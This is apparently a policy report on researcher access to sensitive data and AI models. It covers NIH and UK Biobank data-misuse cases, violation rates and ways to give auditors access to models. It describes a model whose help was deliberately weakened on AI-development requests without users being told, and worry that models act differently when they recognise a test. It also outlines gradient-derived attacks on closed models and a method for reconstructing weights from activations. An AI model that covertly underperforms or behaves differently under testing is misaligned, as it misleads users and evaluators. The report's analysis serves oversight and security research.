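The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs a vetted-access program much closer to what an AI developer might set up. NIH maintains or supports 28 repositories of human genetic data and restricts access to 21 of them, according to GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025). Researchers describe their project, and an NIH committee decides whether it fits what the data's donors consented to.

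In 2018 Bryan Pesta, a tenured professor at Cleveland State University, made three requests for data on about 10,000 young people in the Philadelphia area. According to a federal appeals court opinion, *Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ. et al* (White, 2025), both Pesta and the university could use the data only for the project in the request and share it only with people the request covered. They also had to protect the data and report every year on its use.

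Pesta proposed to study sex differences in cognitive ability, then ancestry and mental health, and then how well genetic scores for education and schizophrenia work across ethnic groups. In August 2019, he and three co-authors published a paper suggesting that genes partly explain differences in average intelligence between Black and white Americans. Mainstream geneticists have rejected the group's work as biased and unscientific, according to McIntire's *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (2026).

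Academics at other institutions complained about the paper. Twenty days after publication, NIH ordered Pesta to stop using the data, but it took until May 2021 to rule on the case. It found that he had done research that did not match his second request, had uploaded some of the data to a server in the Netherlands without permission, and had failed to report the 2019 paper when he renewed his access. NIH barred him from the database for three years, its most serious penalty ever for a lead researcher. The university dismissed him in 2022.

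Pesta denies misleading NIH and points out that his third request mentioned intelligence and separate analyses of white and African American samples. However, McIntire quotes an email in which John Fuerst, a graduate student who helped draft the requests, called the focus on sex differences "a sneaky way" to get the data. The upload to the Dutch server is the clearest violation because Pesta acknowledged it, though he called it an oversight.

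Pesta argued in court that the university had fired him for the paper's conclusions. The appeals court ruled against him in November 2025 because he lacked evidence that the university's stated reasons were a pretext, according to Bloomberg Law's *Professor Loses Appeal Over Firing for Racial IQ Gap Article* (2025). Pesta (2026) argued in a petition to the US Supreme Court that the university was equally at fault for breaking what he called obscure research rules. NIH had questioned whether the university trained its staff properly.

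The penalties did not lead to the data's return. In August 2021 NIH cited Fuerst's apparent possession of the Philadelphia data and his refusal to destroy it. Pesta had analyzed the data with Fuerst on a home computer and told university investigators he could not be certain whether Fuerst had copied it.

NIH also approved Pesta's request for more data while it was investigating him, about a year after the order to stop. The data came from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which had collected brain scans and DNA from more than 11,000 children. McIntire counts at least 16 papers about race and intelligence that the group produced from children's data. Some of Fuerst's co-authors, including a freelance researcher in China, were not eligible for access to the ABCD data.

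Families learned of this only when a reporter contacted them, because the study's leaders had decided that telling them would do more harm than good. The ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* later said that the applicant had given misleading information and that the data contained no names, addresses or phone numbers.

British authorities had blocked one of Pesta's co-authors and his European colleagues from the UK's repository as "not bona fide researchers". That may not have been enough, as *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, mentions a group promoting racist pseudoscience that was filmed in 2024 claiming to have the data. The same kind of check did little in the United States because the applicant there was a university professor. AI developers that verify only the head of a laboratory have the same weakness.

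### Health data on GitHub

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health, lifestyle and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers. It accepts researchers from universities, companies, charities and governments around the world. From 2012 it let them download data, without names or addresses, to their own computers. Each institution signed a three-year contract that forbade it to share the data and required it to delete its copy at the end.

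Many scientific journals ask authors to publish their computer code, and some researchers who put code on GitHub uploaded participants' data along with it. The Guardian reported in March 2026 that this had happened dozens of times. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*.

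With a volunteer's cooperation, the Guardian's reporter found their hospital records using only a month and year of birth and the details of a major operation. Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, replied that in 14 years there had been no evidence of anyone being identified unwillingly. This is compatible with the reporter's test, which shows that an employer or relative who already knows a few facts could find the rest, because such a person would have no reason to tell UK Biobank.

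UK Biobank responded with takedown notices, as Meta did after the LLaMA leak. Each takedown removes only the copy that UK Biobank has found. By late April 2026, the privacy researcher Cynddl had counted 110 notices, aimed at 197 code repositories from 170 developers (*UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*).

UK Biobank doesn't know how many old copies of its data remain. About 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before 2024, and UK Biobank (2026) found that about 700 institutions had not confirmed deletion after their contracts ended. If all of those are among the 1,500, nearly half failed to confirm. Many may have deleted the files and ignored the reminder, and some that did confirm may have missed a copy on an old laptop. UK Biobank had the right to audit the institutions, and its oversight committee has now told it to start.

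### Three listings on a Chinese marketplace

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace. Staff examined more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered consulting or statistics that anyone could download for free, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants, and one advertised data on all 500,000.

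UK Biobank traced the listings to approved projects by comparing screenshots and samples with its own records. In one case, a screenshot of some participants' code numbers was enough, because it could tell which project had received those numbers. The numbers work much like the watermark on Mistral's leaked model.

The head of a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital told UK Biobank that a postgraduate had used a registered colleague's login, exported the data and offered it for sale. The head of a project at Tongji Hospital said a temporary employee had done something similar. Neither seller was registered on the project, and both had used the login of someone UK Biobank had approved. UK Biobank could not independently verify what the hospitals said.

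The screenshot in the remaining listing matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset that Beijing Chao-Yang obtained from the seller matched a different project, led by a hospital in Shanghai. UK Biobank banned Beijing Chao-Yang and a partner hospital while it investigated, and said it might reconsider. A marker in the data can therefore point to an institution that may have done nothing wrong.

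Alibaba removed the listings within about a week of the email, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data through them. UK Biobank banned the institutions it held responsible and required the Second Xiangya project to delete its data. The British data regulator began looking into whether someone outside UK Biobank had committed a crime. In June UK Biobank was still going through platform logs that went back to mid-2024, so it was unclear how long the exports had gone undiscovered.

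UK Biobank was already searching for exposed data but had missed all three listings. An independent expert who reviewed the case concluded that without the email, UK Biobank might never have found out about them.

### What changed when the data stayed on a hosted platform

By the time of these listings, UK Biobank had already moved to a system where researchers analyze data without taking a copy, a change that many people recommend for AI models. It opened a cloud platform for this in 2021, partly because the volunteers' full genome sequences were too large to send out. In mid-2024 it made the platform the default for all its data and marked the original files as not downloadable.

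Researchers still needed to export their results, such as tables and charts for a paper, and nobody checked those files. UK Biobank believes that the people behind all three listings altered participants' records and exported them as if they were results. The platform's operator checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened.

Hosted access therefore changed who could leak data and how, but it did not stop leaks. A researcher with a downloaded file could expose it by carelessly publishing a folder, while someone leaking data from the platform had to disguise the records and break an explicit rule. The platform probably prevented many accidental leaks, but UK Biobank has not published counts of postings before and after the change that would confirm this. The three listings contained ordinary tables of data, not the full genome sequences, which researchers had never been able to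 download.

UK Biobank's oversight committee is a little optimistic in expecting the GitHub problem to disappear once researchers no longer hold the underlying data. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* warns that scripts written for the platform can also carry participants' data into published code.

After the leak, the platform allowed UK Biobank to shut out every user at once and stop all running analyses, which it did on 23 April. UK Biobank had no comparable control over the roughly 1,200 projects that still held downloaded data, the last of which will not end until April 2027.

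The shutdown was hard on honest researchers. UK Biobank told 28,582 of them by email that it expected to reopen the platform in early May. Some replied that they might miss thesis deadlines or be unable to finish funded projects. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported on 13 November, almost seven months later, that the platform would reopen in stages, with tighter checks on researchers and institutions, more active monitoring and stronger penalties. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a session on 16 December about what they can export from the new version.

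UK Biobank decided not to reopen until it could check everything researchers wanted to take out. It estimated that doing this by hand would require more than 80 full-time staff, and it expects to have an automated system between April and June 2027. It had been planning that system since early 2025, so it knew about the gap at least a year before anyone is known to have exploited it.

Automated checks that search for tables of patient records may also miss a file of model weights, because it looks different. The committee warned that if researchers train a model on participants' records, someone could later prompt the model to reproduce them.

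In the United States, NIH's All of Us program, which is collecting health and genetic data from at least a million people, had a similar gap. The program requires researchers to work on its cloud platform. GAO reported that the program carries out random audits and that the platform raises an alert when someone moves a large amount of data. Federal auditors still recommended a control to prevent downloads of restricted data, according to Digital Health Insights. FedScoop's Alder reported that the program had rated its systems as moderate risk because NIH had not told it that genetic data matters for national security. The auditors described a risk rather than a known leak, but their recommendation suggests that UK Biobank's mistake was not unusual.

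Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the UK Biobank case to argue that custodians rely too much on checks before granting access and should keep supervising researchers afterward. The evidence supports this. UK Biobank vetted and trained its researchers and required yearly reports, but none of these measures revealed that two researchers had either let a colleague use their accounts or failed to protect their logins.

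### NIH's limits on users in other countries

In April 2024, NIH told its committees to reject new requests from six "countries of concern": China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. In April 2025, it closed its restricted repositories to institutions in those countries altogether. Researchers there had made about 7% of the roughly 47,200 requests in fiscal year 2023, and almost all of that 7% came from China.

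NIH said a few requests had raised doubts about who was really applying, and that it lacked the staff to check them all. But its own record gave little support for a rule based on location. GAO obtained details of 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024, and NIH officials said none involved a country of concern. The rule is also easy to evade by lying. In 2024 a researcher in China got the ABCD data by faking an affiliation with an American university, according to a former NIH official and the study's co-director, whom McIntire interviewed.

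The UK Biobank listings seem to give only limited support to NIH's approach. UK Biobank traced all three to hospitals in China, but it found them by searching a Chinese marketplace, where sellers in other countries would be unlikely to advertise. Chinese institutions also accounted for about one in five successful applications to UK Biobank, according to the BMJ editorial. The developers who exposed UK Biobank data on GitHub were spread around the world.

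NIH also tightened its security standard for everyone who holds restricted genetic data, starting in January 2025. Michelman (2026), in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, reports that the standard has delayed projects and led researchers to look for workarounds. GAO had found that NIH did not check whether researchers followed its existing rules, such as encrypting the data, and looked into an institution's security only when it suspected a problem. NIH (2025) cited that finding in December 2025 when it proposed revising its data-sharing policy.

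### How often researchers break the terms

Unlike AI developers, both custodians have released enough figures for a rough violation rate. McIntire found 63 cases since 2007 in which someone had improperly released NIH data, used it for an unapproved purpose or left it open to theft. NIH says it approved more than 92,000 access requests in that time, which gives

63 ÷ 92,000 = 0.07%,

or about seven violations per 10,000 approvals.

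This total is hard to reconcile with GAO's figures. NIH's committees approved about 78% of requests, which would mean roughly 36,800 approvals in fiscal year 2023 alone, or 40% of the 18-year total. NIH may count renewals in one figure but not the other. At the 2023 rate, NIH would have approved about 217,000 requests in the period GAO examined. Ten of the 40 violations in that period were only failures to cite a database. The other 30 give a rate of 1.4 violations per 10,000 approvals.

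| Program | Known violations | Compared with | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, since 2007 | 63 incidents | 92,000 approved requests | 7 |
| NIH, July 2018 to May 2024 | 30 violations | About 217,000 approvals, if every year was like 2023 | 1.4 |
| UK Biobank, data on GitHub | 170 developers | 28,582 researchers | 59 |
| UK Biobank, data for sale | 3 listings | 28,582 researchers | 1 |

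UK Biobank's GitHub rate is more than eight times NIH's higher figure, but this does not mean that its researchers were that much more careless. One rate is per researcher and the other is per request, and a researcher may make many requests. Some of the 170 developers may also have copied files from others without being registered with UK Biobank. Differences in detection probably matter even more, since anyone can search GitHub, while a copy on a private drive stays hidden.

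The rate for the sale listings divides them by the number of registered researchers, but the two sellers whom the hospitals identified were not registered. A developer that counts only the people it has approved would make the same mistake when someone else borrows an approved user's login.

All these rates are minimums because they count only known violations. NIH learns of violations from researchers' own reports, from people who admit a mistake and from whistleblowers. Pesta's case was discovered because his group published a paper, and the Xianyu sellers had to advertise to find buyers.

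The figures also do not separate universities from companies, hospitals or the custodians themselves. Apart from missing citations, the most common violations in GAO's list were research outside the approved request and security breaches such as compromised servers, with seven of each. In at least one other case, NIH's own systems let unapproved people see the data.

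## What researchers need, and ways to provide it without handing over a copy

Hosting a model, as UK Biobank hosts its data, helps science only if researchers can still do their work. With AI models, whether they can depends heavily on their field.

### What each field uses

Besides their 12 interviews, Bucknall and Trager analyzed 66 papers on AI safety: 30 that five AI companies and research groups had published since 2020, and 36 that cited those papers.

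They divided access into five types: sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting a model's internals, modifying those internals, and a type they call "meta". Sampling means sending prompts and collecting answers, sometimes with their probabilities. Meta access covers information and related material, such as training data or a family of models that differ only in size.

| Field | Papers | Used a model their own organization built | Used an API | Used open weights | Used several routes | Most important access |
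|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | Fine-tuning, model families |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Sampling, model families |
| Interpretability | 25 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | Inspecting and modifying internals |
| Robustness (how well a model copes with attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Fine-tuning, probabilities, gradients |

No alignment or interpretability paper relied on an API alone. Company researchers studied their own models in 26 of 37 papers. Academics did so in only one of 18, while ten of their papers used open weights and five used an API. The sample probably overstates how common internal access was, because it started with papers from organizations that build models.

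Projects that nobody was able to start also don't appear in published papers. The interviews give some evidence of them, though 12 people are too few to estimate how many projects the field has lost. Seven interviewees, all mainly academics, said access often decided what they worked on. One needed to fine-tune a model because the whole project was about how fine-tuning changes behavior.

Seven of the 12 also mentioned abilities that appear only in larger models. One example was remembering that *x* stands for a certain word and using *x* correctly later in a conversation. The best open models of 2023 struggled with this, so there was little point in using them to study it. Open models have improved greatly since then, but researchers still can't use them to study abilities that only the newest closed models have.

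Eight interviewees complained about missing information. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who explained a model's odd behavior by assuming that the developer had trained it on human feedback, and later learned that the developer had not. A sentence of documentation could have prevented the mistake. Developers have some reason to keep such information secret, since even a model's size can give competitors a target, but many of these details are much less sensitive than weights.

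One interviewee said that interpretability researchers would "need everything". Yet Bucknall and Trager left access to model internals out of their recommended research API, because internals were sensitive and the methods for studying them were immature. Most interpretability work in 2023 used small models anyway. The API would have served evaluation well but done little for interpretability, which needed the deepest access.

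### Why auditors want to look inside

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who see only a model's answers will miss serious problems. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so the results depend on which ones the auditor chooses. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model toward a failure. Researchers used this method on open models to develop attacks that turned out to be among the most effective against GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed.

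Internal access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Prompts can expose this behavior, but if they don't, the auditor may just have tried the wrong ones. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a classifier to detect the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information, although the classifier may have been too simple to find it.

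*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Auditors can easily send a model many prompts, and its answers show how it behaves in practice. These are good reasons to start with black-box tests, but a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates.

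Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators, each combining access to the model with information about it. Black-box access with basic documentation might be enough for a minor update. A large jump in ability might justify grey-box access and more detail about the developer's own tests. They reserve white-box access and full documentation mainly for the biggest advances, or for cases where a release depends on the result.

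Researchers also need enough time. The EU's Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Less than a week is enough to rerun existing tests but rarely enough to design new ones, even with deep access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and proposes audits of whole companies at four levels of assurance. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Auditors would also need to interview staff and see governance records, which few academics need to do. A university program could therefore be much narrower than an audit and still be useful.

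### What restriction costs

Restricting access could delay safety research at a bad time. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, argue that if today's models are fairly safe and later ones are not, now is an especially valuable time to study them. They also warn that restrictions could concentrate decisions about AI in fewer hands. But they admit that there is little evidence about the risks and benefits of different kinds of access.

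Some restrictions are legal. A researcher who tests a model's safeguards may have to break the developer's usage rules, and could lose their account or be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* called for protecting such researchers in 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* now recommends "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith research and audits, provided that auditors follow established practices. This condition is sensible because unconditional protection could excuse a careless team that leaked what it found.

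Researchers also use models as assistants. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, warns that developers' employees may get much better models than outside safety researchers do. It calls for equal access so that outsiders can put large amounts of AI labor into making AI safer. Unlike an auditor, someone who uses a model to write code or analyze data doesn't have to see inside it.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

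Anthropic angered many such users in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on the 9th with a 319-page document describing the model and its safety measures. One paragraph disclosed that when Fable detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building systems to train large models, it would deliberately give weaker help without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that protests began within hours.

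Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of all traffic, but the affected requests came from a small group, so the share of that group's traffic would be larger. If 1% of all traffic concerned AI development, for example, the limits would affect 3% of AI development traffic.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while weakening it for others. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic also criticized the policy.

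Anthropic dropped the secrecy by the next day but kept the restriction. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. Flagged requests would now go visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes longer, and that a hidden safeguard could be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. It warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests at first.

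Anthropic had a real security reason for the secrecy, but hidden limits are particularly bad for research. A team measuring how well Fable could do AI research might have recorded a low score and published it as the model's true ability. If the refusals had been visible, the team would at least have known which results to discard. Anthropic could also have exempted approved researchers, though it would have had to check who they were and protect their accounts.

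### What a research API can safely return

The ways of giving researchers deeper access without a copy of the model differ in how well they prevent five kinds of leakage: theft of the weights, copying of the model's abilities through its outputs, unapproved use of a model with reduced safeguards, theft of credentials, and exposure of confidential findings.

A research API lets a researcher send a prompt and request certain internal values. The server checks that the project has permission, runs the model and returns the answer with those values. This allows work on robustness, fine-tuning and some interpretability. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, a closed model, as an example, though it offered much less than a full research API would.

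An API prevents someone from simply copying the weights file, but it can reveal weights indirectly. At many points, a model multiplies a list of incoming numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*, to get a list of outgoing numbers, *y*:

*y* = *Wx*.

If *x* contains *d* numbers, a researcher who sees both lists for *d* sufficiently different tokens can calculate the whole table. With the incoming lists as the columns of *X* and the outgoing lists as the columns of *Y*, the solution is

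*W* = *YX*⁻¹.

In the largest LLaMA model, *d* is 8,192 at many of these steps, so about 6,000 words of text could be enough to recover one table, apart from rounding errors. For a table with 8,192 rows and columns, the researcher would have to download about 268 megabytes of activations, twice the size of the table. Repeating this throughout the model would recover most of its weights.

A developer can prevent this by never returning complete activations from both sides of the same table. It could instead train a probe, a small classifier that looks for one concept in the activations, and return only the probe's results. Bucknall and Trager point out that researchers can use a probe without seeing the exact values. But this would frustrate a researcher who doesn't yet know which concept to look for.

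A research API does little to prevent the other leaks. Users can still distill the model, and access to output probabilities can make each answer more useful for training a copy. Someone who stole an API key could use a helpful-only model if the project had access to one, and the researcher still holds any confidential findings.

### Experiments on hosted weights

For deeper work, a researcher can send a program to the computers that hold the model and get back only the program's output. This "de facto white-box" access allows nearly all the research that a local copy would. NDIF already works this way for models with public weights, but a closed model would need much stricter controls, because a malicious program could return the weights as its output.

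The developer can limit this risk by first giving the researcher a mock model, a harmless model with the same structure as the real one, to test the program on. The developer then inspects the finished program, runs it on the real model and checks the output before releasing it. OpenMined, a group that develops ways to analyze data privately, has proposed this method for audits.

This approach suits planned tests better than exploratory research. An interpretability researcher often looks at one result before deciding what to try next, so a two-day review after every step would make an afternoon's work take weeks. The mock model would also have to reveal something about the real one's design. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees doubted that outsiders could study a model's internals without knowing the number and size of its parts.

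Hosted experiments can prevent theft of the weights if the checks on outputs work. Those checks can also slow distillation, and the need for approval makes a stolen login less useful. But the researcher still learns the results, which may be confidential.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data and programs hidden even from the machine's operator. The developer and the researcher agree on what program may run, and the hardware then produces a signed record of the program that both can check. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the researcher sends in the encrypted test questions. The enclave decrypts and uses them internally and releases only the agreed result.

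The main benefit of an enclave over ordinary hosting is that the researcher can also keep secrets, such as test questions, from the developer. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows an auditor's questions could change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Enclaves are therefore best for repeatable tests with a fixed output, such as a score.

An enclave that returns only a score prevents distillation and exposes little about the model's internals. Someone with a stolen login could at most run the approved program. But the enclave would return the weights if the approved program were written to output them, so someone still has to inspect the program. The score itself can also be confidential if it shows that a model is dangerous.

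Charnock and colleagues think privacy tools of this kind must become more efficient on large computations before developers can rely on them at scale. They also note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Enclaves are reasonable for a few important tests, but using them to serve thousands of academics would be burdensome for now.

### Work on the developer's premises

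A developer can also invite researchers to work in a secure room, give them a computer with no outside connection and check what they take out. The researchers could use almost any method, including ones that need full access to the weights, and could change an experiment as soon as they saw a result. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive information only to some members of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

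On-site work makes it hard to remove weights or large numbers of outputs. A stolen password is of little use to someone who can't enter the room, and a model with reduced safeguards has no outside connection that could be used in an attack. But researchers remember what they learn and might tell a colleague. Casper and colleagues also doubt that, without new legal duties, developers could enforce confidentiality rules on visitors as effectively as on their own employees.

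Travel makes this option expensive and excludes some people. A professor who teaches every week can't easily spend a month at a company in San Francisco, and a foreign student may need a visa. This option would work best for short projects that need the deepest access.

### Studies that return only aggregates

Some researchers want to know how people use AI, so they need data from conversations more than access to the model. Anthropic (2026) described a spring 2026 pilot with a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May without reading any of them.

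A researcher wrote a question, such as what kind of advice a person wanted, and Claude answered it for every conversation. Anthropic's tool grouped the answers into categories and calculated the percentage in each. Anthropic reviewed the results for legal and privacy problems before releasing them to the researchers. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude work that affected others or was hard to undo.

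This arrangement gives researchers no weights, no endpoint with reduced safeguards and no large set of answers to train on. A stolen researcher account would reveal little if it held only results that had already passed review. Confidential findings are the main remaining risk. In each study, Anthropic altered or removed categories that described how users had evaded its safeguards, and told the researchers why. These changes affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations.

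The privacy protections also made errors hard to find. Claude could put conversations into misleading categories if a question was badly worded, and nobody could read the originals to check. Anthropic's own staff usually refine their questions over several weeks, but repeating the privacy review for every revision would have made the outside studies impractical. So the researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there failed on the real data. A mock model could mislead researchers in the same way.

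Anthropic's contract allowed it to review papers for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but not to block inconvenient findings. Those terms are fairly generous, though a company could dispute the accuracy of a conclusion it dislikes. Researchers at Imperial College London audited the privacy protections. Anthropic called the pilot slow and resource-intensive and has not yet decided whether it can expand the program.

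The table compares the alternatives, assuming that the developer configures them well.

| Method | Research it suits | Leaks it largely prevents | Leaks that remain | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | Robustness, fine-tuning, some interpretability | Direct copying of weights | Distillation, reduced-safeguard use, credentials, findings; weights if it returns too much | OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, a closed model |
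| Hosted experiments | Most interpretability and fine-tuning | Weights and bulk outputs, if someone checks the results | Findings; some risk from credentials and reduced-safeguard models | NDIF, with public weights |
| Secure enclave | Fixed tests with secret questions | Weights, distillation, reduced-safeguard use and most credential theft | Findings; anything the approved program releases | Proposals for private model evaluation |
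| On-site work | Almost any | Weights, distillation, credentials and outside use of a reduced-safeguard model | Findings and know-how | Nuclear inspections |
| Aggregate-only queries | How people use AI | Weights, distillation, reduced-safeguard use and most credential theft | Some findings; users' privacy if categories are too specific | Anthropic's pilot with Claude, a closed model |

### RUSI's controls and who would pay for them

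Hurel and colleagues propose controls that developers could combine with any of these methods. Under the principle of least privilege, each person gets only the access their task requires. An evaluator who needs answers to 500 questions would get an endpoint for that test, not a general account. Credentials should expire automatically when the project ends, and someone should work through a checklist to close accounts and look for dormant ones. These steps would fix the problem of students leaving without anyone telling the developer.

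Other controls include hardware security keys, session logs, and an assessment of the evaluator's security before access begins. Both sides would have to report breaches. Researchers would have to disclose dangerous capabilities to the developer within an agreed number of hours, in return for legal protection if they acted in good faith.

Some controls could conflict with good research. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require evaluators to destroy data and forbid them to log answers the way someone distilling the model would. But scientists need to keep answers so that others can check their work. A contract could let the developer keep a sealed copy for later verification, so that it also wouldn't have to rely on a laboratory's word that everything had been deleted. Their list of controls also has no separate entry for tampering with a model, although they consider permission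 to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access.

The paper divides its controls into 21 groups. It makes developers responsible for eight, including all the technical ones, and developers and evaluators jointly responsible for the other 13. This division does not settle who pays. A developer would presumably pay to build an enclave or an API with expiring keys, and a university would pay for training, secure computers and staff to close accounts.

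That division favors large institutions. A university with a central security office could spread the cost over many laboratories, but a small college might have to spend more on compliance than its credits are worth. Developers also have limited reason to pay. Bucknall and Trager warn that the financial and computing costs may discourage them unless outside research benefits them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies, governments and philanthropists jointly fund better audit technology. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers assign a staff member to coordinate evaluations, and that common standards be adopted so that each evaluation doesn't begin with a new negotiation. For universities, a shared research service could cost less than building a secure system for each laboratory, but a fault in it would expose many projects at once.

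### Wider exposure and unexamined models

Even with these controls, each new user is another person an attacker can trick, and each new system, including a research API built to protect the model, can have a flaw that exposes it. This is the strongest security objection to researcher access because it doesn't depend on researchers being careless or dishonest. Bucknall and Trager, who favor more access, concede that it necessarily gives attackers more opportunities. Hurel and colleagues found some risk in every type of access they examined.

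Researchers reply that refusing access is also risky. If outsiders can't test a model properly, its developer may release it without knowing about a dangerous ability. RUSI's summary of the framework recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

The reply is most persuasive for tests before release, when the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. It is weaker when a laboratory wants a model with its safeguards off for a project that would work just as well with them on. It also depends on whether outsiders find problems that the developer's staff would miss. Charnock and colleagues expect that they will, because outsiders bring different expertise and methods, but their paper doesn't measure how often they do.

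It is also uncertain how much exposure outside researchers would add. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with enforceable duties might be no more likely to leak than employees. They add that employees may carry more know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. Ten outside researchers would add few people to a developer with thousands of staff, and if they worked on the developer's computers, they would not add another copy of the weights.
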